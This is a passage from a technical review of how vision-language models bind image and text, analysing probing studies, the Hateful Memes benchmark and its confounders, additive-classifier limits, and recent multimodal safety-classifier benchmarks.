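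They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a particular fact from a frozen model's internal vectors. UNITER and LXMERT produce one vector for an image and caption together. The probe received two such vectors and had to pick the one from the correctly matched image and caption. After training on 300 items, it scored 48.5% to 54.5% on the other 100 for LXMERT, and 52.2% to 59.5% for UNITER. Control probes, trained and tested with half the labels flipped, scored 42.2% to 58.5%. The joint vectors may therefore lack information about the relation, but 300 items is also very little training data for a four-layer probe.

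In their last experiment, Diwan and colleagues tested whether the captions in each pair were too alike. They produced up to about 20 rewordings of each caption, changing "a human viewing a cat on a screen" to "a person who looks at a cat on a screen", for example. For LXMERT and UNITER, a linear classifier could completely separate the rewordings of one caption from those of its partner more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 20% when the rewordings were grouped at random. Yet including the rewordings in the matching scores raised the group score only from 2.75% to 3.25% for LXMERT (two items) and from 7.25% to 8.25% for UNITER (four items). Diwan and colleagues conclude that the difficulty probably lies in connecting the text to the image.

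The CLIP result complicates this conclusion, because the classifier separated CLIP's rewordings only 3.5% of the time. But the classifier's settings probably account for this. It never separated CLIP's rewordings when they were grouped randomly, even though a few dozen distinct points in a space of several hundred dimensions can almost always be separated, however they are grouped.

### A bag of words only when image meets text

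Koishigarina and colleagues tested CLIP's two encoders separately, using generated scenes with two objects. For each kind of object, they trained one linear probe on image vectors and another on text vectors. The cube's probe, for example, had to name the colour of the cube. The test scenes contained pairings that the probes had not met in training. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Scenes | CLIP choosing between two captions | Image probe | Text probe | CLIP with a linear correction |
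|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (coloured shapes) | 58 | 96 | 100 | 95 |
| PUG:SPAR (animals) | 53 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| PUG:SPARE (animals, positions randomised) | 50 | 95 | 100 | 94 |

CLIP scored close to chance when it had to choose between the right caption and one with the properties swapped. The probes, which used only an image or only a caption, were almost always right. Koishigarina and colleagues conclude that CLIP behaves like a bag-of-words model when it matches images with text, but not within either one.

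They compare the probes' accuracy with chance, which is 12% for eight possible properties and 25% for the four in PUG:SPAR. A fairer baseline is about 50%, because a vector that only listed both colours would let the probe guess between the two. The probes score far above that too. But *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) found that probes could identify whole objects 71% of the time from an untrained image encoder and 60% from an untrained text encoder, compared with 96% and 100% for CLIP. A successful probe therefore shows that the encoder's output still contains the information, but doesn't show that training taught the encoder to bind.

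As Koishigarina and colleagues added objects to the scenes, the accuracy of the image probes fell from about 90% to about 60%, while that of the text probes stayed above 80%. In another test, a classifier had to detect one red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, and it was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects. This is weaker evidence of binding than it seems, because a vector that recorded only the number of red things and the number of cubes would also reveal the extra sphere.

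The decline could begin inside the image network or happen when the network condenses its vectors for separate patches of the picture into one. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) tests for the second possibility with a small selector that reads the patch vectors of a frozen encoder. If the selector finds a combination that can't be recovered from either the average of the patch vectors or the summary vector, the information was lost when the network condensed the patch vectors.

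The linear correction in the last column of the table tests the joining step directly. It leaves both encoders frozen and multiplies the text vector by a matrix A before the comparison:

s(I, T) = u · (A v)

Training starts with A as the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and uses captions with swapped properties as wrong answers. The matrix has about 590,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 428 million in the whole model. It raised CLIP's accuracy on PUG:SPARE from 50% to 94%. Since A can't restore anything that the vectors lack, both encoders must have kept the binding. The correction also aligned the image and text probes more closely, raising the cosine between their weights on CLEVR from 0.20 to 0.75.

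On real photographs, a correction trained on COCO raised CLIP's score on ARO's relations test from 63% to 82% and its accuracy on SugarCrepe's swaps from 62% to 74%. These gains are harder to interpret than results on the generated scenes, where neither colouring is more natural than the other. Image vectors tend to share a common direction, so the correction can raise the score of natural-sounding captions whatever the picture shows, which improves results on both photograph tests. The correction also made CLIP slightly worse at classifying pictures of single objects.

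Uselis and colleagues offer a reason why the image and text encoders are misaligned. They found that CLIP's vector for a two-object scene is roughly the sum of one vector for each object, which is why probes can identify the objects. But the vector for "red cube" doesn't follow from those for "red" and "cube" by any simple rule. When they trained small networks to predict CLIP's image vectors from a list of colours and shapes, the predictions for unseen objects gave the right combination less than 20% of the time. If each encoder has largely memorised its combinations, the two share no rule that would make them agree on a new one.

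### One long caption or several short ones

A model might also fail on a long caption because of the number of things in it. In *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) separate the two causes with 87,000 caption pairs. They break each caption, such as one about a dark brown sofa in a living room, into short statements, one for each object, property and relation. They make a false version of every statement, for example by changing "sofa" to "chair", and make the same change in the full caption. A model passes the composed test if it scores the true caption above every altered one. It passes the decomposed test if it scores every true statement above its false version.

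In most cases, models did better on the separate statements. For captions with objects and relations, the gap was 17.6 points for OpenCLIP, 8.6 for SigLIP 2 and 2.7 for PE-CLIP, all dual encoders. For captions that also included properties, the gap for the same models was between 0.8 and 2.6 points. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that combining the parts does hurt performance but explains only some of the failures.

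Their gap doesn't measure binding, though, because every edit brings in something new instead of swapping two things already in the scene. A bag-of-words model that adds up a score for each word would give the same score difference between "sofa" and "chair" in both tests, so its gap would be zero.

The two tests also have different chance levels. With five statements, random scores pass the composed test 1/6 of the time and the decomposed test 1/32 of the time, so chance alone produces a gap of −13.5 points. The positive gaps may therefore understate how much performance drops when a model has to combine the parts. The negative gaps of CE-CLIP, a model trained on hard negatives, don't prove that it combines parts well.

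Another of their results is easier to interpret. With the number of wrong captions fixed at four, each additional property in a caption lowered accuracy on property changes by 2.4 to 4.1 points in every model. Adding other kinds of elements usually lowered accuracy less and sometimes raised it. So models have trouble keeping track of many properties even when nothing is swapped, which fits the finding that the image probes did worse in crowded scenes.

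### Whether one vector can hold it all

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that no training could fix the problem. They claim that if a space of unit vectors compared by cosine represents which objects are in a picture, it cannot also represent binding, spatial relations or negation. For binding, the argument has three steps:

1. A picture of a car and a ball must score higher with "car" and "ball" than with the names of absent objects. They take the best vector for this to be the sum of the car's vector and the ball's, rescaled to length 1.
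2. Making an object red shifts its vector slightly towards the text vector for "red", by the same amount for the car as for the ball.
3. The picture of a red car and a black ball then gets the vector for car + ball + red + black, with suitable weights. A black car and a red ball give the same sum, so the two pictures have identical vectors.

The third step follows from the first two, but neither of those has to hold. Many vectors would rank present objects above absent ones, and Kang and colleagues pick the one that maximises a particular total. They also assume that the vectors of all objects roughly cancel out. Adding a small component specific to "red car" would give the two pictures different vectors without changing the ranking of objects.

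Lo proves that this escape is available in general. With N numbers per vector, some arrangement meets the requirements for both object recognition and binding in scenes of up to N/2 objects, or 256 objects for CLIP's 512 numbers. The proof covers objects and their properties but not spatial relations or negation. However, Kang and colleagues' arguments about those two also rely on the sum in step 1, so they have the same weakness.

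Uselis and colleagues showed that training can produce such an arrangement. They trained small dual encoders from scratch on artificial scenes described by symbols and tested them only on objects absent from training. With 400 possible objects, the models had to be trained on about half of them to bind the rest reliably. With 2,500 or more, about 30% to 40% was enough. The successful models behaved as if they multiplied vectors for colours and shapes as well as adding them. The formula that best predicted their scene vectors included one product across both objects, with different vectors for the first object and the second. Swapping the colours changes that product from red₁ × cube₁ × blue₂ × sphere₂ to blue₁ × cube₁ × red₂ × sphere₂, but doesn't change a plain sum of red, blue, cube and sphere.

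A narrower limit may remain for nested descriptions. Lo considers codes that build each phrase's vector by adding its parts and rescaling. If every phrase has b parts, a swap D levels down changes the final similarity by 2/bᴰ. In simulations with 512-number vectors and two parts per phrase, the change was clearly distinguishable from noise only for swaps up to two levels down. Encoders that use another kind of code can avoid this limit.

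### Observations that would decide between the explanations

Kang and colleagues say that re-projecting CLIP's vectors cannot help, because swapped scenes have the same vector. Their claim is wrong for colours, where the linear correction, which is a re-projection, worked. Nobody in these studies has run the same test on roles. That test would need pairs such as a dog chasing a cat and a cat chasing a dog, and a probe that predicts which animal is chasing.

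The linear correction is also hard to reconcile with the finding that CLIP memorises its combinations. A matrix trained on some combinations of colour and object should work on new combinations if the encoders are only misaligned, but its accuracy on them should fall towards 50% if the encoders have memorised each combination separately. The published test of the correction was not designed to measure accuracy on new combinations.

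The checks below narrow down why a single model fails on a single relation. Each check applies only if the model has passed the ones above it.

| Check | Likely fault if the model fails |
|---|---|
| Find the right item among hundreds of unrelated ones | It doesn't recognise the objects or the setting |
| Detect a modify edit to the same object | It misses the detail, whatever the relation |
| Read the relation from the image's patch vectors with a probe | The image encoder |
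| Read it from the single image vector | The step that condenses the patches |
| Read it from the caption vector | The text encoder |
| Match new combinations after a linear correction | The encoders use codes that no simple mapping connects |

If the model passes every check but still fails without the correction, the fault is in the joining step. The probes need training scenes that vary the relation independently of everything else, and controls with shuffled labels. To test the training objective, an engineer has to train two copies of the model on the same data, giving only one of them swapped captions as wrong answers. If only that copy improves on relations that were not in its training data, the objective was at fault.

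## Hateful memes and their harmless twins

In Winoground and similar tests, a model judges whether a caption fits a picture. Testing a harm classifier requires pairs in which one member is harmful and the other is not. The best-known source of such pairs is the Hateful Memes dataset, which Kiela and colleagues at Facebook published in 2020 and researchers still use to compare classifiers.

The pairs come from benign confounders, which are harmless twins of a hateful meme made by replacing only its image or only its text. Kiela and colleagues argue that classifying a hateful meme and both kinds of twin correctly requires multimodal reasoning, or reasoning about the image and the text together. A model does need both inputs to get all three right, but it doesn't need to relate them, because it can score the image and the text separately and add the scores.

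### From public posts to 10,000 memes

The dataset defines hate narrowly. A meme is hateful if it attacks people, directly or indirectly, because of a characteristic such as ethnicity, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability or immigration status. The attack can be violent or dehumanising speech, a statement of inferiority, a call for exclusion or segregation, or mockery of a hate crime. Insulting a famous person for some other reason or attacking a terrorist group doesn't count. The skunk meme is mean but not hateful by this definition. Kiela and colleagues used examples like it to avoid displaying real hate.

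They built the dataset in five steps:

1. From more than a million images in public social media groups in the United States, they removed duplicates and images that weren't memes. This left 162,000.
2. Annotators threw out memes that weren't in English or that broke other rules, such as bans on nudity and calls to violence. They also threw out memes with slurs, which are hateful whatever the picture. About 46,000 remained.
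3. For each of these, annotators searched the Getty Images library for a photograph that would preserve the meaning, and rebuilt the meme around it. If they found none, they dropped the meme.
4. Other annotators rated each rebuilt meme as hateful, not hateful or uncertain, and experts settled serious disagreements.
5. For each hateful meme, annotators looked for a new image and a new text that would make it harmless.

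Rebuilding the memes solved a licensing problem and removed differences between meme-making tools that a model might have used as a shortcut. Kiela and colleagues report three raters per meme in one place and five in another. Agreement between raters was 0.68 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so some labels are debatable.

The fifth step also sorted the hateful memes into two types. A meme is multimodal hate if annotators found both a new image and a new text that made it harmless. It is unimodal hate if one part is hateful by itself, and that part was nearly always the text. The dataset has 10,000 memes, including 1,000 in the test set. The stated mix of the test set is 40% multimodal hate, 10% unimodal hate, 20% twins with a new image, 20% twins with a new text, and 10% random harmless memes.

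### Three memes that a sum can separate

In one example from Kiela and colleagues, the words "look how many people love you" appear over a picture of a tumbleweed, which is mean. The same words over a crowd are kind. Changing "love" to "hate" in the tumbleweed version also makes the meme harmless, because the picture then suggests that nobody hates you.

As with the skunk and the roses, a classifier that sees only the text or only the image must get at least one of these memes wrong. But suppose a classifier gives 1 point for a tumbleweed, 0 for a crowd, 1 for "love" and 0 for "hate", and calls a meme mean if the total is above 1.5:

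| | "love you" | "hate you" |
|---|---|---|
| Tumbleweed | 1 + 1 = 2, mean | 1 + 0 = 1, harmless |
| Crowd | 0 + 1 = 1, harmless | Not in the example |

All three labels are correct, although no step relates the picture to the words. For example, the tumbleweed gets its point regardless of the text. This argument, the fourth meme and the accuracy ceilings below do not come from Kiela and colleagues.

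### The fourth meme

The empty cell in the table is "look how many people hate you" over a crowd, which is mean again. The classifier gives it 0 points and calls it harmless. Choosing other points can't fix this. Let a be the score of the image, b the score of the text and t the threshold. To get all four memes right, the classifier needs

a(tumbleweed) + b(love) > t
a(crowd) + b(hate) > t
a(crowd) + b(love) ≤ t
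a(tumbleweed) + b(hate) ≤ t

Adding the first two lines shows that the four scores total more than 2t, and adding the last two shows that they total at most 2t. Both can't be true, so comparing the sum of two scores to a threshold can't label all four memes correctly, no matter how sophisticated the networks that produce the scores are.

One yes-or-no fact about the image and one about the text make four combinations, and there are 16 possible rules for labelling them. Hessel and Lee (2020) state in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* that a sum can reproduce 14 of these rules. The exceptions are the rule that exactly one fact must be true and the rule that both or neither must be. The first three memes fit a simpler rule, "mean if the scene is empty and the text mentions love", which a sum can reproduce. The fourth meme breaks that rule, so only "both or neither" fits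 all four.

For most hateful memes, changing both the image and the text doesn't produce another harmful meme. The skunk meme's harmless twins, for example, supply a picture of roses and the text "skunks have a very particular smell". Together these are odd but harmless, so a classifier that adds separate scores for the image and the text can label all four memes correctly. To defeat such a classifier, a test maker has to find memes that become harmless when only the image or only the text is changed, but are harmful again when both are changed.

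The three-meme argument extends to the whole dataset if each twin's new image or text appears in no other meme. Suppose an additive classifier scores a hateful meme above the threshold. One twin has the same text and a new image, and a low enough score for that image puts the twin below the threshold. A low enough score for the new text does the same for the other twin. Neither score affects any other meme, so a table with one score for each image and one for each text could label every meme correctly.

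### How far the text alone could go

A similar calculation gives a ceiling for text-only classifiers. It uses one lookup table with the best possible label for each text in the test set, and another for each image. The calculation assumes that texts and images recur only between a hateful meme and its twins.

| Kind of meme | Share of test | Text-only lookup | Image-only lookup | Sum of two scores |
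|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal hate | 40% | Right | Right | Right |
| Unimodal hate | 10% | Right | Right | Right |
| Twin with a new image | 20% | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Twin with a new text | 20% | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Random harmless meme | 10% | Right | Right | Right |
| Accuracy | | 80% | 80% | 100% |

The text-only lookup fails only where a harmless meme has the same text as a hateful one. The 80% is a minimum for a perfect lookup, which can do better by marking a text as harmless if the hateful original is in another part of the dataset or if several harmless twins share that text. The stated shares are also approximate. *FBHM* (Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) reports 490 hateful and 510 harmless memes in the test set, not 500 of each.

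No real classifier has such a table, so these ceilings don't predict actual accuracy. They show which explanations a high score can't rule out. Kiela and colleagues write that using only one input will lead to poor performance, but a text-only classifier could reach 80% accuracy on the mix of memes. *SAFE-MEME* (2024) found that a text-only model was competitive in practice on another set of memes with confounders, because many of the hateful texts were openly offensive.

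Pair accuracy would reveal when a classifier relies on text alone. Such a classifier gives a hateful meme and its harmless twin the same label if only the image differs, so it gets 0% of those pairs right. However, researchers usually report averages over all memes.

### What the 2020 results show

The main measure for Hateful Memes is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hateful meme gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50%. The text-only lookup, with a score of 1 for hateful texts and 0 for the rest, would get 80%. These are some of the original test results, averaged over three training runs:

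| Model | How it uses the image and the text | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | Image only | 53.7 | 52.7 |
| BERT | Text only | 69.0 | 62.8 |
| Late fusion | Averages an image score and a text score | 69.3 | 63.2 |
| MMBT-Grid | Processes whole-image features with the text | 69.5 | 62.8 |
| MMBT-Region | Processes features of separate regions with the text | 73.8 | 67.7 |
| VisualBERT COCO | Processes region features with the text, after training on captioned photographs | 75.4 | 69.5 |
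| Trained annotators | See the whole meme | Not reported | 84.7 |

Text alone scored well below its ceiling, so the confounders made the task hard for the language models of the time. Late fusion, a purely additive model, gained almost nothing over text alone.

Much of the best models' lead may come from recognising more in the picture, although Kiela and colleagues conclude that models with more advanced ways of combining the inputs did better. Late fusion and MMBT-Grid use features from the same image network, and in the table, processing those features together with the text raised AUROC by only 0.2 points. Switching from whole-image to region features raised it by 4.3 points. Region features also raised the score of an image-only model, from 53.7 to 57.7.

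The training data did little to make models combine image and text. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (Lippe, Holla and colleagues, 2020) reports that 1,750 of the 3,050 hateful memes in the training set are unimodal, so a model could learn to recognise more than half of the hateful examples from one input alone, usually the text. In the test set, only a fifth of the hateful memes are unimodal.

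### Twins chosen to fool VisualBERT

Kiela and colleagues used a harder test set of 2,000 memes for the final phase of a competition at the NeurIPS 2020 conference. Lippe and colleagues counted 729 examples of multimodal hate, 597 ordinary confounders and 674 confounders chosen because VisualBERT misclassified them. The set has no unimodal hate, so detecting openly hateful text no longer helps a classifier. Lippe and colleagues came fourth with an AUROC of 80.5, which isn't directly comparable with scores on the original test set.

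Choosing twins this way removes shortcuts that VisualBERT relied on, and it penalises other models more if they rely on similar ones. It doesn't force a model to use interactions, because each extra twin with a new image or text also adds a new score, which an additive classifier can set as needed.

Lippe and colleagues also report results by kind of twin, which is rare. Their models did well on twins that kept the image and changed the text, but struggled on twins that kept the text and changed the image. (They call the second kind "text confounders" because the text is shared. Kiela and colleagues call them "benign image confounders" because the image is new.) The finding is qualitative, but a classifier that relied mostly on text would make these errors.

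The word counts published with the dataset help explain the pattern. "Dishwasher", which some memes use to demean women, is among the ten most common words both in multimodal hate and in the twins with a new image. The twins with a new text have a different vocabulary, in which "love", "day" and "world" are among the most common words, so a model can often recognise them from the text alone.

To make their model use the image more, Lippe and colleagues showed it the new-image twins three times as often during training. This alone made no clear difference to AUROC on the development set, which was 79.6 with the extra examples and 79.8 without them. In *Labels or Input?* (2025), generated harmless memes raised one model's F1 score only modestly, from 69.6 to 71.3.

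### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Classifiers have since come close to human accuracy on the original test. Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection*, trained the generative model Qwen2-VL-7B in two stages. They first fine-tuned it to label memes as benign or hateful. Then they froze it and trained a small network on top to place each meme near similar memes with the same label and away from similar memes with the opposite label. This model reached an AUROC of 91.1 and an accuracy of 82.1%, compared with 86.3 and 78.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its accuracy was 2.6 points below the annotators' 84.7%, slightly more than the margin of error of about 2.4 points for 1,000 test memes.

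Other recent methods have similar scores. *Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists an accuracy of 81.2% for MemeReason, which is based on Qwen3-VL-8B. The paper's own method teaches a model background knowledge about memes before teaching it to label them. With this method, the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B reached 80.2%, compared with 72.2% with ordinary fine-tuning.

These averages are a poor measure of accuracy on the twins. A classifier with 82.1% accuracy could classify every other kind of meme correctly but get only 10.5% of the twins with a new image right. That is an extreme case, but only separate scores for each kind of meme could rule it out. A newer dataset from *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) would make a similar breakdown easier, because it marks whether the cue that changes a meme's label is in the text, the image or both.

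The scores also depend heavily on training with this dataset. When Mei and colleagues trained their model on memes about COVID-19 instead, its accuracy on Hateful Memes fell to 69.3%, even though it could still look up labels of similar memes in the Hateful Memes training set. Without this lookup, its accuracy was 64.3%. The two datasets define harm differently, which explains some of the drop, but a general grasp of how pictures and words combine should have carried over better.

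General-purpose models have improved without such training. GPT-4o got 65.0% in Mei and colleagues' tests, and GPT-5-mini got 74.2% in Bhaskar and colleagues'. Bhaskar and colleagues also built a new set of memes that varies the rhetorical device and the target group separately, and on it GPT-5-mini scored little better than chance. That set also includes disguised spellings and coded symbols, so the low score doesn't by itself show that the model failed to relate image and text.

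A model can also label a meme correctly while misreading it. Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, describe a racist meme that GPT-4o mini correctly labelled as hateful. The model's explanation treated the neutral wording of a common meme format as the problem and ignored the phrase that made the meme hateful. An explanation may not reflect how a model reached its label, so this is weak evidence of the cause, but counting correct labels would not have revealed the problem. Asking a model for an explanation before the label does not reliably improve the labels either. Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO-HM*, found that earlier explain-first methods did worse than simple fine-tuning.

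### Removing the interaction from a model's scores

A model that can use interactions may score higher for some other reason. *Hate-CLIPper* (2022), for example, explicitly computes interactions between image and text features and reached an AUROC of 85.1, far above the late fusion model of 2020. But it also started from CLIP's encoders, which are stronger than the earlier ones.

Hessel and Lee devised a more direct test called EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive projection). It replaces a trained model's scores with the closest scores that an additive model could give:

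1. Run the model on every image in the test set with every text, including combinations that never occurred. For N memes this gives N² scores.
2. Average each text's scores over all images, and each image's scores over all texts.
3. For each real meme, add the average for its image to the average for its text, and subtract the average of all N² scores.

As a formula, with a bar for an average and a dot for the input it is taken over, the new score is

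ŝ(I, T) = s̄(I, ·) + s̄(·, T) − s̄(·, ·)

Hessel and Lee prove that no additive model has a smaller total squared error over the N² scores than EMAP. With two images and two texts, EMAP removes the interaction d from the original score s₁₁ = m + a + b + d, leaving m + a + b.

If a model gives 1 to the mean memes about the tumbleweed and the crowd and 0 to the harmless ones, every average is 0.5. EMAP then gives all four memes 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, so its scores no longer separate the mean memes from the harmless ones. If the fourth meme were harmless and the model scored it 0, EMAP would give the remaining mean meme 0.75, its twins 0.25 and the fourth −0.25. A threshold of 0.5 would still label all four correctly, even though the model's original scores contained an interaction. A drop in accuracy under EMAP therefore shows that the model's correct labels depended on interactions. If accuracy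 does not drop, an additive version of the model would have done as well.

Hessel and Lee first checked EMAP on two sets of questions about pictures, both balanced so that neither the picture nor the question would be enough on its own. EMAP lowered the accuracy of LXMERT, a fusion model, from 70.3% to 40.5% on one set and from 60.3% to 41.0% on the other. They then tried seven tasks that had not been balanced this way, such as judging the intent of Instagram posts or the sentiment of tweets. Removing the interactions from the best model made essentially no difference on six of them and lowered the score by 2.4 points on the seventh.

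Hateful Memes was not among those tasks. Running EMAP on its 1,000 test memes would take a million model runs, but Hessel and Lee suggest using repeated random samples of 500, which need 250,000 runs each. A large drop in accuracy under EMAP would show that a classifier relies on interactions between image and text, but not that it understands relations, because a memorised association between skunks and words about smell can also be an interaction.

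A meme's text is usually printed on its picture, so the image-only baseline and EMAP both need pictures with the words removed. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) found that CLIP did much better with only the image than with only the text, probably because it can read the printed words. An "image-only" score from such a model already includes the text and may include its interaction with the picture. Kiela and colleagues rebuilt the memes with a tool that also saved them in a format from which the text can be removed.

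## Safety classifiers when harm lies in the combination

Hateful Memes covers attacks on groups of people, but a safety classifier also has to recognise combinations that point to self-harm, fraud or violence. A photograph of a rooftop and the sentence "I've always wondered what falling feels like" are each harmless, but together they suggest that someone is thinking of suicide. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a test of 8,187 image-text pairs in 15 categories of harm.

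### Separate labels for the image, the text and the pair

Palaskar and colleagues at Apple collected separate labels for each item's image, its text and the two together. Each label is safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline content, such as a history question about a genocide, deals with a harmful subject without promoting harm. A language model generated subjects for pictures, the researchers retrieved real photographs of them, and a model then produced a text for each photograph. Expert annotators, usually three per item, labelled the texts and the combinations. No photograph appears twice, so VLSU contains no minimal pairs.

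The researchers tested 17 models and plotted results for five of them by label pattern. These five were right about 90% of the time when the image, the text and the pair were all unsafe, but only 20% to 55% of the time when only the combination was unsafe. Guessing among the three labels would give 33%. Few items have this second pattern. The published agreement figures for it cover 126 pairs of annotators, which suggests about 40 items and a margin of error of 12 to 15 points either way. That sample is large enough to establish a large drop but too small to rank the models.

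VLSU's overall score is a poor measure of this ability, because the text alone nearly determines whether a pair is labelled unsafe. Unsafe text always makes the pair unsafe, and 2,401 of the 2,689 unsafe pairs have unsafe text. By these counts, a classifier that ignored every image but labelled every text correctly would catch 89% of the unsafe pairs and raise no false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe pairs caught with the share of alarms that are correct, would be 94.3%. The best F1 among the 17 models was 74.6%, and human annotators reached 91.0%. GPT-5 mislabelled about 1,500 pairs, and at most 288 of those can be unsafe pairs without unsafe text.

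*More Than Sum of Its Parts* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) labels hateful content in a similar way. Its dataset, H-VLI, has 5,569 image-text pairs at three levels of difficulty. In a "normal" item, one part is hateful but the other makes it harmless. In a "hard" item, two harmless parts are hateful together, or two hateful parts are harmless together. By definition, a classifier that flags a post whenever its text or image is hateful by itself gets every "easy" item right and every normal or hard item wrong. Accuracy by level therefore shows whether a classifier does more than apply this rule.

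H-VLI has several weaknesses. Qwen models proposed labels for the text alone and the image alone, and annotators saw these before choosing the final label. Agreement between annotators was 0.59, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.94 after the researchers discarded 2,593 items that lacked a consensus. Many of the harder items have captions from AI models, while the easy ones come from an existing dataset of real posts, so a classifier might learn to recognise the source.

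### Right about both inputs, wrong about the pair

In 34% of the errors on VLSU pairs, the model had labelled both the image and the text correctly, while the other 66% involved a mistake about the image, the text or both. Palaskar and colleagues conclude that the 34% show a definite gap in combining the two. That is the most likely explanation for a case like the rooftop, but many items depend on severity, which people also disagree about. Where the image and the text were both borderline and the pair was unsafe, two annotators chose the same label only 54% of the time. A model that answers "borderline" for such a pair may have understood the combination.

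Palaskar and colleagues also point out that models were more accurate on single inputs than on pairs. GPT-4o labelled 79.0% of texts, 71.8% of images and 51.3% of pairs correctly. The baselines for these figures differ, because always answering "safe" would be correct for 53% of texts and 52% of images, while the best single answer to give for every pair, "borderline", would be correct for only 40%. GPT-4o is 26 points above the baseline on texts, 20 on images and 11 on pairs, so it seems weaker on pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro is 28, 21 and 25 points above the same baselines, so by this measure it handled pairs no worse than images.

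*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) examined the explanations that models give with their labels. One item shows banknotes coming out of a machine, with the words "look like a million bucks", which together suggest counterfeiting. A model described the banknotes and explained the idiom correctly, but labelled the combination harmless. Saha and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini rate explanations from six open models on 96 items. At least 87.5% of the explanations adequately described the image, and at least 87.5% adequately described the text. Only 52% to 76%, depending on the model and the prompt, adequately explained why the combination was harmful.

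### The same picture with another text

Saha and colleagues built their test set, MuPHI, from pictures and captions that are harmless apart and harmful together. They generated each picture and printed the caption on it. For the harmless version, they printed different text on the same picture. The set has 659 harmful and 971 harmless items, covering hate, physical harm, sexual content and fraud. Among the recent tests, MuPHI comes closest to true minimal pairs with harm labels, because the picture stays the same while the correct label changes.

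Saha and colleagues measured pair accuracy, which they call the correct flip rate. The best result was 35% on 457 MuPHI pairs and 25% on 1,050 pairs from Hateful Memes that share a text but not an image. Tossing a coin for each item would also get 25% of pairs right, but it would give the two members different labels half the time. In almost all settings, the models gave different labels less often than that, and their usual error was to give both members the same label.

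With a plain prompt, the open models had macro-F1 scores (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless items) between 45.9 and 67.3 on MuPHI. Saha and colleagues attribute these low scores to the models labelling harmless items as harmful. GPT-5.5, the only model that reliably recognised harmless items, scored 81.1. Asking the models to describe the image and the text separately before combining them raised the scores of all six open models on MuPHI, but only three of them improved on Hateful Memes.

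A classifier could pass MuPHI without using the picture. The harmful captions come from an earlier dataset, while a language model wrote the harmless ones when asked for positive phrases. Udandarao and colleagues found the same kind of asymmetry in SugarCrepe, and a text-only classifier could learn it. Consistent with this explanation, Qwen2.5-VL-7B fine-tuned on MuPHI's labels had a macro-F1 of 91.6 on new MuPHI items but only 58.7 on Hateful Memes. However, the two sets also cover different harms, which could explain the gap. Training a text-only model on MuPHI would show whether the captions alone are enough to pass.

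A test can also keep the whole post the same and change the policy, so that the correct label depends on the rules in force. *SingGuard* (2026), from the AI Security Lab at Ant Group, includes such a test. A classifier that has memorised which content is bad gets one label wrong whenever two policies require different answers. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 64.65% accuracy, and a version of SingGuard trained on such examples averaged 74.15%. This tests whether a classifier uses the policy, but not whether it relates the image to the text.

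### A lamp, a fork and an outlet

*MiSCHiEF* (Banerjee, Madi and colleagues, 2026) presents 190 pairs of everyday scenes, each with one safe scene and one dangerous one. In one pair, a woman plugs a lamp into an outlet in the safe scene and a fork in the dangerous one. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the captions, and an image generator drew one scene and edited it to make the other. People checked the results.

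Each pair is a two-by-two item with closely controlled images, but the task is to match captions with pictures, not to label harm. A model could get every item right and still label a fork in an outlet as safe. The fork example is also a modify edit, so a model can choose the right picture by detecting a fork, without recognizing how the woman is using it.

GPT-4o picked the right image for a caption 93% of the time and the right caption for an image 86% of the time. Given both images and both captions at once, it matched them correctly in only 57.9% of pairs. Banerjee and colleagues put chance at 25%, but it is 50% if each image must go with a different caption, because only two answers are then possible. The four open models scored between 43.7% and 51.1%, which is no better than guessing if chance is 50%.

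GPT-4o's drop is probably due to the format of the question. Matching one caption to the right image also determines which image the other caption belongs to. Even if GPT-4o matched each caption independently, with 93% accuracy it would get both right in about 87% of pairs, far more than 57.9%.

A yes-or-no version of the task separates two kinds of error. In a home-monitoring system, accepting a safe caption for a dangerous picture would mean missing the danger, and accepting a dangerous caption for a safe picture would raise a false alarm. GPT-4o made the first error 11% of the time and the second 17% of the time. InternVL made the first error 79% of the time.

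Banerjee and colleagues conclude that models are better at confirming correct matches than at rejecting wrong ones. On the safety pairs, however, GPT-4o and Phi 3.5 both rejected wrong matches more reliably than they confirmed correct ones.

### Harm spread over several pictures

Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, tested combinations of images without any text. Their dataset has 1,434 unsafe sets of images in which each image is harmless by itself. One set shows scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down, which together suggest an overdose. For most sets, a language model described a harmful scene and divided its clues among several images, which an image generator then drew.

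The dataset also has an equal number of safe sets. The instructions for choosing topics asked for subjects that would suit both an unsafe scene and a closely matched safe one. But Lv and colleagues scored every set separately, so their results do not include pair accuracy. The test had 287 unsafe and 287 safe sets. In one version the models received the pictures separately, and in another they received them merged into a single image. These are the percentages of correct labels:

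| Model | Unsafe sets, separate | Safe sets, separate | Unsafe sets, merged | Safe sets, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 5.6 | 99.3 | 9.4 | 98.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6 | 93.7 | 58.5 | 89.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 81.2 | 71.4 | 90.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1 | 67.3 | 64.1 | 90.9 |
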